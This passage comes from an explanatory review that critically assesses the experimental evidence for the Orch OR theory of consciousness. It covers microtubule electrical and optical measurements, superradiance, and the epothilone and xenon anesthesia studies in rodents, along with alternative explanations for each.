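Reimers and colleagues extend their objection about the missing qubit to Bandyopadhyay's data. Hameroff answers that the qubit is a collective dipole along a spiral row of tubulins, which can point in either of two directions or in both at once. He suggests that the resonances may be Fröhlich's common oscillation, the state that Reimers's group calculated would be incoherent. The electrical recordings can't distinguish a dipole that points in both directions at once from one that flips back and forth.

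### Replication and the neuron experiments

Echternach, who is sympathetic to the quantum hypothesis, writes that the electrical results come largely from one group and "await independent replication". Other laboratories have found electrical activity in microtubules. Hameroff cites, for example, María del Rocío Cantero and Horacio Cantiello, who reported oscillations at around 100 hertz. Their work supports the idea that microtubules are electrically active, but not the megahertz peaks or the triplet pattern.

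The method makes replication hard. According to Saxena and colleagues, the earlier measurements were "difficult to follow" because they needed about 400 separate circuits, one for each frequency. In their own work, they deleted any peak that also appeared when the circuit was open or shorted, rather than subtracting the background signal. These choices leave much to the experimenter's judgment, so a blinded repeat in another laboratory, with empty electrodes and unrelated proteins as controls, would be more useful than further peaks from the same group.

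Bandyopadhyay's group has since studied living neurons by inserting a fine platinum needle, insulated with glass and coated in gold, into cultured cells. The platinum picks up megahertz and gigahertz signals from the filaments inside, while the gold records the slower signal of the membrane. Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The century-old picture of a nerve spike is wrong*, say that the filaments fire 250 microseconds before the membrane does. Hameroff adds that particular branches of an axon fired when their fast oscillations matched those in the cell body, sometimes that of a different neuron. He suggests that electric fields or "possibly quantum entanglement" link the two.

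An early signal could come from ordinary electrical activity, and a correlation between two cells is far from a test of entanglement. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that in the 1960s Alan Hodgkin and others got neurons to fire after dissolving the filaments, but they argue that the filaments control the timing of spikes rather than produce them. The group has also reported fast signals from the human scalp, but scalp recordings cannot identify microtubules as the source, let alone show a superposition in them.

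### Energy moving between tryptophans

The optical experiments come from other laboratories and use more standard methods. They rely on tryptophan, one of tubulin's ring-shaped amino acids, which absorbs ultraviolet light and then glows for a few nanoseconds. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), including Hameroff and Penrose, used this glow to measure how far energy travels through a microtubule.

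The group attached a dye to some of the tubulins. When energy from an excited tryptophan reaches a dye molecule, the tryptophan stops glowing early. They added more dye, measured how much the glow shortened, and calculated that the energy travels 6.6 nanometers in microtubules, about the width of one tubulin, and 4 nanometers in loose tubulin. A simulation based on Förster theory, the standard account of energy hopping between molecules, gave only 1.5 nanometers.

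Kalra and colleagues then added anesthetics at a concentration of 50 micromolar. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometers with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane, reductions of about 16 and 13 percent. They call the method reliable only to an order of magnitude, but comparisons between samples measured in the same way should be more reliable.

Kalra and colleagues report that picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye, so the effect is not specific to anesthetics. In their computer models, the two anesthetics bound weakly at 16 places on tubulin, with no preferred site. They suggest that the drugs change how the protein screens electric fields, an ordinary chemical effect.

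The experiment did not measure coherence. Energy can move without it by hopping at random from one molecule to the next, and the calculation of the 6.6 nanometers is based on this kind of diffusion. The gap between measurement and simulation might mean that an excitation spreads over several molecules at once. But Kalra and colleagues also note that Förster theory is inaccurate for molecules as close together as some of tubulin's rings.

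In *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, Roeloffs and Tuszynski (2026) cite this work as showing quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds at room temperature. Tuszynski also co-authored the original study. In a two-dimensional random walk, the measured distance and diffusion rate correspond to about 3.5 nanoseconds, so the duration is plausible for the excitation. Any excited molecule is in a quantum state, including one in a fluorescent lamp. Five nanoseconds is close to the 10⁻⁸ seconds of the fast version of Orch OR, so the result would be important if it were the lifetime of a superposition. However, it is the lifetime of an excitation, and any superposition may have decayed much earlier.

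### Superradiance

Superradiance occurs when molecules that lie close together share one excitation and emit light jointly, faster than any of them would alone. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, simulated it in structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans. Without disorder, the brightest states emitted hundreds to thousands of times faster than a single tryptophan.

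Those large factors are theoretical. At room temperature, heat spreads the excitation over many states, most of which are much dimmer. In a simulated bundle of 91 microtubules, increasing the number of tryptophans from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the predicted brightness by only about 1 percent.

What the group measured was the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample gives back as light. They could do this only for tryptophan, tubulin and single microtubules. Their 2023 preprint gives these values:

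| Sample | Yield with 280 nm light (%) | Yield with 295 nm light (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 1.1 |
| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 1.3 |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 1.6 |

According to Echternach, the published paper gives 6.8 percent for tubulin at 280 nanometers, which would make the rise on assembly steeper. At 295 nanometers, where only tryptophan absorbs, the rise is less than twice the combined uncertainty. The microtubule values are midpoints between upper and lower limits because the group had to correct for light scattered by the microtubules.

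A higher fluorescence yield is consistent with superradiance but doesn't prove it. The yield is Γ/(Γ + Γₙᵣ), where Γ is the rate at which the sample emits light and Γₙᵣ is the rate at which it loses energy in other ways, so it rises if emission speeds up or if the other losses shrink. Babcock and colleagues consider smaller losses unlikely because losses seemed to grow when tryptophan was part of tubulin. However, their model had predicted a slight rise in yield at that step, and they observed none. Measuring the fluorescence lifetime in the same samples would separate the two rates.

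Even confirmed superradiance would be weak evidence for Orch OR. When only one excitation is present, coupled classical antennas also show faster collective emission. Roeloffs and Tuszynski put the emission time at about 2 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 50,000 times too short for the fast version of the theory. They emphasize that larger networks resist disorder better, and infer that size may help preserve coherence. But the disorder in Babcock's simulations is a set of fixed differences between tryptophans, while decoherence comes from changes over time. Babcock and colleagues say that better models must include the protein's vibrations.

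Both optical studies used ultraviolet light. Its photons carry around 160 times the thermal energy at body temperature, so heat alone would almost never excite tryptophan this way. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the faint light from a cell's own chemistry might do so, though they say the connection is far from clear. Kalra and colleagues think living things are unlikely to use tubulin to harvest light.

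Supporters of Orch OR have presented these optical findings as confirmed predictions of a research program with Templeton funding. The claim is partly right, since two anesthetics did reduce energy movement, as the theory predicts. But the convulsant also reduced it, and testing two drugs at one concentration cannot show whether the effect follows anesthetic potency. Babcock's group tested no anesthetics. Conventional chemistry also predicts energy transfer between tryptophans, although it underestimated the distance.

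### Whether anyone has measured long-lived coherence

Echternach writes that no one has measured the decoherence time in intact microtubules. Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026) write in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* that no study has shown entanglement or long-lived coherence in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems. The 2026 review *What is quantum biology?* treats large-scale coherence in living things as an open question.

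In 2022, Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez claimed that an MRI signal following the heartbeat in awake people was evidence of entanglement in the brain. Warren disputed this interpretation, and Arias-Carrión and colleagues list blood flow and motion among the classical explanations that remain possible.

Echternach proposes to measure coherence in microtubules with two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy, which hits a sample with very short laser pulses and records how its response depends on the delays between them. Coherence between excited states would appear as oscillations in the signal, and the time the oscillations take to fade would give the coherence lifetime. Researchers saw such oscillations in photosynthetic proteins from 2007 onward and interpreted them as long-lived electronic coherence, but later work attributed much of the signal to molecular vibrations. A microtubule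 experiment would therefore need controls, such as tubulin with some of its tryptophans replaced.

Echternach expects any coherence to last picoseconds, perhaps tens of picoseconds. That would be longer than Tegmark estimated, but still hundreds of times shorter than the fast version of Orch OR requires.

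## Do anesthetics act through microtubules? The epothilone experiments

If anesthetics abolish consciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that binds to microtubules should change how easily an animal loses consciousness under anesthesia. Ma and Wang make the Orch OR version of this prediction more specific, saying that microtubule stabilizers should delay or weaken anesthesia. Testing this requires only an anesthetic and a stabilizer that reaches the brain.

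Anthony Allison and John Nunn proposed in *The Lancet* in 1968, before Orch OR existed, that anesthetics act on microtubules. Their explanation relied only on ordinary chemistry, so a positive result in the epothilone experiments would fit either their theory or Orch OR.

### The rat experiment

Orch OR's supporters most often cite a test from Wiest's laboratory. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, put eight male rats, one at a time, in a chamber with 4 percent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex. They counted the reflex as lost when a rat lay on its back for 30 seconds without getting all four paws under it.

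After each timing, the team injected the rat under the skin, at first with only the solvent. After the last of its three to six baseline timings, each rat instead received 0.75 milligrams of epothilone B per kilogram of body weight. Another 8 to 11 sessions followed, nearly all with solvent again, though two rats got a second dose of the drug after two weeks. Earlier work by another group found that epothilone B stayed in the brain for at least 16 days, so one dose can cover such a long period. The observers did not know which injections contained the drug.

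Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose the reflex after epothilone B. The average delay was 69 seconds (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016). Khan and colleagues classed eight of the 76 measurements after the drug as outliers. Without them, the delay was still statistically significant, but the interval dropped to 13 to 43 seconds, so a few very slow sessions account for much of the 69-second average.

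### Drug effect or tolerance

Every rat got the drug in the second phase, and no comparison group went through the same schedule on solvent alone. Other changes over those weeks could also have caused the delay, since the rats grew older and heavier and the sessions went from an average of 3.1 days apart to exactly 2. Blinding the observers protects against biased timing but not against order effects.

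The obvious alternative explanation is tolerance, since animals can become harder to anesthetize with repetition. Khan and colleagues reply that during the first phase, the rats lost the reflex sooner by 1.3 seconds per day. Because the later sessions were closer together, they also looked at pairs of first-phase sessions exactly two days apart. In these pairs, the time to lose the reflex increased by 2.5 seconds per day, which would add 40 seconds over 16 days, less than the observed 69 seconds. They consider this estimate conservative because the increase did not differ significantly from zero and because the same calculation showed a decrease in four other rats that never received epothilone.

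Sixteen days is a reasonable span because it is roughly the time between the midpoints of the first and second phases. The daily rate is less reliable, since it comes from only 20 pairs of sessions and its 95 percent interval runs from −10.5 to +14.5 seconds per day. At the upper end, tolerance would add about 230 seconds, so the data don't rule out a larger contribution than 40 seconds. Even 40 seconds would be more than half of the measured delay, and it falls within the interval that remains after the outliers are removed.

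The four rats not given epothilone B also took longer to lose the reflex over about 70 days of sessions. Their time rose by 69 seconds, equal to the supposed drug effect. At that rate, about 1 second per day, it would rise by only 16 seconds in 16 days. But after a 41-day break, the team anesthetized the same rats more often, every 2.65 days on average, and their times rose by 4.5 seconds per day. The main group slowed at the same rate after epothilone B. Over 16 days, that rate adds 72 seconds, enough to explain the whole result without any effect from the drug.

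These four rats are an imperfect comparison because they were older, weighed more than twice as much and had a long history of anesthesia. The rates are also uncertain, because the interval for the main group after the drug just includes zero. Still, Khan and colleagues go too far when they write that their study "establishes" action on microtubules as a mechanism of isoflurane. Epothilone B may well have delayed anesthesia, but showing this would require a second group of rats given only the solvent.

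The time to lose the reflex also depends on how fast the gas reaches the brain. A rat that breathes more shallowly loses the reflex later even if its brain is just as sensitive, and Khan and colleagues report no measurements of breathing. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis*, a 2025 mouse study of a different question, avoids this problem. The mice breathed the gas for four hours at a constant concentration that anesthetizes about half of mice, and their reflex was checked every three minutes during the last two hours. The mice were also randomly assigned to treatment or control.

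### Epothilone D in mice

Li, You and colleagues (2025), a group based at Massachusetts General Hospital, ran a larger experiment with randomized groups, published in *BMC Anesthesiology* as *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*. They gave male mice one of four drugs for two to five weeks. Epothilone D and paclitaxel stabilize microtubules, while vinblastine makes them disassemble. Morphine does not target microtubules but changes the amounts of tubulin and related proteins in the brain.

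About a day after the last dose, blinded observers raised the isoflurane from 0.4 to 1.4 percent in steps of 0.1, waiting 15 minutes at each step. This gave the half-effective concentration, at which half the mice lose the righting reflex. A lower value means the mice are more sensitive to isoflurane. Each group had 11 or 12 mice.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Half-effective isoflurane, drug (%) | Half-effective isoflurane, saline (%) |
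|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilizes | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilizes | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Vinblastine | Destabilizes | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Morphine | Indirect | 1.16 | 0.97 |

Epothilone D, the closest relative of the drug in the rat study, made the mice about 23 percent more sensitive. At a fixed 1.2 percent isoflurane, they also tended to lose consciousness sooner and wake later, although neither difference was statistically significant. Khan and colleagues found the opposite. Vinblastine and paclitaxel shifted sensitivity in the direction that Orch OR's supporters predict, but the shift with paclitaxel was only 7 percent.

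The control group was also least adequate for paclitaxel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that plain saline was not the ideal comparison, because they had dissolved some of the drugs in other liquids. Going by their recipe, each paclitaxel injection contained about 1.3 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, and the animals received three injections a week for four weeks. Repeated doses of alcohol can make an animal more resistant to anesthetics. The epothilone D injections contained about an eighth as much alcohol.

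The mouse results have other weak points. Epothilone D changed the acidity and carbon dioxide level of the blood. Vinblastine barely enters the brain, yet it had one of the largest effects, so it may have acted outside the brain. The two saline groups, tested about three months apart, differed widely in how long they took to lose consciousness.

Ma and Wang write that this study "broadly replicated" the rat result. That is wrong for the prediction they state, because the stabilizer most like the one in the rat study made anesthesia easier. *Conscious active inference II*, by Wiest and Arjan Singh Puniani, makes the more careful claim that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane anesthesia. This is accurate, but it leaves out that epothilone acted in the opposite direction.

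Both results could be right. The rats received one or two small doses, while the mice received a related drug daily for fourteen days, at almost three times the dose per kilogram. In cultured neurons, the effect of epothilone D can reverse with dose. According to *Epothilone D alters normal growth, viability and microtubule dependent intracellular functions*, a very low concentration raised the level of MAP2, a protein that stabilizes microtubules in dendrites, and a concentration a thousand times higher lowered it. Li and colleagues suggest that their drugs had different effects because the drugs bind tubulin differently. If any of these explanations is correct, "stabilizers delay anesthesia" is no longer a general prediction. Its supporters would have to say in advance which drugs, at which doses, should increase sensitivity to anesthetics and which should decrease it.

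### Tadpoles and surgical patients

Two older studies motivated the rat experiment. In 2013 Emerson and colleagues found that immobilizing tadpoles took more of an anthracene-based anesthetic after treatment with epothilone D or another stabilizer, discodermolide. Epothilone D also weakened the effect of a neurosteroid anesthetic. These results agree with those in rats and disagree with those in mice, but neither anesthetic is a gas. Their paper's title attributes the effect to "direct modulation of microtubule stability", which is a conventional mechanism.

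Linganna and colleagues (2015) compared breast cancer patients who had received taxanes, the family of stabilizers that includes paclitaxel, with patients who had not. During surgery, the taxane patients' blood pressure rose more at the incision, and they needed more opioid painkillers. However, Khan and colleagues note that heart rate and the amount of anesthetic did not differ, and that the patients had received many combinations of drugs. Blood pressure can rise in response to the injury of an incision even when a patient is unconscious. Taxanes also damage nerves outside the brain and enter the brain poorly, so the difference may have little to do with consciousness.

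### Wiest's case for a single target

Wiest does not rely on these drug experiments alone. He begins with three regularities in how inhaled anesthetics behave:

- Their potency rises with their solubility in olive oil, across several orders of magnitude and very different molecules. Pharmacologists call this the Meyer–Overton correlation.
- Their doses add up. Half an effective dose of isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane makes one full dose, although isoflurane acts strongly on receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA and cyclopropane hardly does.
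- The effective dose varies little between species, whose ion channels differ a great deal.

Wiest infers that inhaled anesthetics act mainly on one kind of protein that has stayed almost unchanged through evolution. He cites a 2008 analysis by Edmond Eger and colleagues, who found no ion channel, or combination of channels, that fits all the data. They did not rule out microtubules, but this is weak support because few people have tested microtubules as a target. Their analysis also concerned immobility, the failure to move in response to a painful stimulus. Immobility depends largely on the spinal cord, so anesthetics may cause it through a different target than the one through which they cause unconsciousness.

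In 2017 Travis Craddock, Hameroff and their colleagues used computer modeling to support the idea that anesthetics act through microtubules. They calculated how eight anesthetics would alter terahertz oscillations among the ring-shaped amino acids in tubulin, and the predicted change correlated with each drug's potency. Wiest stresses that nobody has reproduced the Meyer–Overton correlation this way for any other candidate target.

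The modeling result may not be specific to tubulin. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* summarizes the model as predicting that potency depends on how easily an anesthetic's electron cloud distorts and how strongly the molecule binds to tubulin. Both properties also affect how well a molecule dissolves in oil, so a similar calculation might succeed for many proteins with water-repelling pockets. Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed in 1984 that anesthetics inhibit luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, at concentrations that match their potency in animals. Luciferase has no role in anesthesia, so a correlation with potency cannot identify the target. Ma and Wang add that computer modeling is still the only evidence that the damping of oscillations in tubulin follows potency.

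### GABA receptors, mitochondria and other targets

Most anesthesiologists expect anesthetics to act on several targets. The best-supported target for isoflurane is the GABA-A receptor, a channel that quiets neurons. The 2026 review *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* says isoflurane works primarily through this receptor. Wiest accepts that the receptor contributes, because mice whose GABA-A receptors don't function are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

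The β3(N265M) mutation, commonly used to test the role of GABA-A receptors, does not switch off their response to isoflurane. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, measured currents through normal and mutated receptors and found that isoflurane still boosted those through the mutated ones. The partial resistance of mice with this mutation may therefore lead us to underestimate how much of anesthesia depends on GABA-A receptors rather than on other targets.

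Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are another possible target of anesthetics. Defects in the first protein complex of their energy-producing chain can make roundworms and children hypersensitive to anesthetic gases. Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012) found in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4* that removing one part of this complex changed sensitivity in mice too. The anesthetic isoflurane also directly activates sleep-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus.

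A change in sensitivity does not by itself identify where an anesthetic acts. In *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia*, mice took longer to become anesthetized and woke sooner after researchers removed their microglia, the brain's immune cells. The paper proposes that losing the microglia changed neural network activity, not that anesthetics work by binding to microglia. Epothilone could likewise change how the brain responds to isoflurane even if isoflurane does not bind to microtubules.

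### From microtubules to quantum states

Even if better experiments confirm that microtubule drugs change anesthetic sensitivity by acting on the brain, connecting that result to Orch OR would still require showing that isoflurane causes unconsciousness by binding to microtubules, and that the binding does so by disturbing a quantum state. None of the animal studies tested either claim.

Anesthetic gases bind to tubulin and to many other proteins. Wiest argues that moderate doses remove consciousness but leave most other functions intact because the quantum state in microtubules is so delicate that even weak binding disrupts it. He thinks binding to other proteins has little effect because their quantum processes are already disordered. Hameroff gives much the same account. Their account would explain the selectivity if such a quantum state existed, but Kalra's finding that two anesthetics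 shorten energy migration in isolated microtubules does not show that it does.

Conventional biology offers several other routes from microtubules to anesthesia:

- **Transport.** Neurons move receptors and synaptic proteins along microtubules. Days or weeks of a microtubule drug could change how many GABA receptors reach the membrane, and so how strongly isoflurane acts.
- **Competition for a binding site.** In Kalra and colleagues' computer models, the places on tubulin where anesthetics bind include those for paclitaxel and vinblastine. A drug already in such a pocket could keep the anesthetic out.
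- **Chemical changes to microtubules.** Anesthetics can add phosphate groups to tau, a protein that steadies microtubules. One study that *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes found this in mice an hour after sevoflurane, and it had faded a day later. It may be too slow to explain how an animal loses consciousness within minutes, but it could matter when anesthesia is repeated.

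Khan and colleagues concede that their results are "potentially consistent with classical models of consciousness". Wiest's case against the transport route rests on experiments that traced isoflurane's weakening of synapses mainly to a synaptic protein, syntaxin 1A, and to mitochondria. But the animals in those experiments had not had epothilone, so the results do not show how weeks of epothilone affect synapses before isoflurane is given.

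Khan and colleagues also call their experiment a more stringent test of the quantum theory, because conventional theories make no prediction about microtubules. That would be true if Orch OR predicted a particular result, but no one has calculated what epothilone does to a quantum state in tubulin. By holding microtubules together, the drug might protect such a state and make animals resistant to anesthetics. It might also disturb the state by binding, as an anesthetic supposedly does, and make them more sensitive. The theory could therefore fit the results in both the rats and the mice.

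The xenon experiments are better evidence for some quantum effect. Xenon is an anesthetic gas whose isotopes are chemically almost identical, but the nuclei of some isotopes have spin, a quantum property that makes them weakly magnetic. In 2018 a team led by Li and Lu reported that isotopes with nuclear spin were less potent in mice than those without. Differences in how easily the atoms' electron clouds distort did not explain the difference in potency. Wiest says the result is baffling if anesthetics work only by ordinary binding. Hameroff has suggested that nuclear spin promotes entanglement between electrons, which would partly offset xenon's anesthetic effect.

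However, the experiment did not examine microtubules, and nuclear spin can influence ordinary chemical reactions. In 2021, Smith, Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues proposed that xenon affects radical pairs, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of these electrons influence which products a reaction yields, and a nearby nuclear spin can change the proportions of those products. This mechanism is quantum mechanical, but it requires no long-lived superposition in microtubules and no gravitational collapse.
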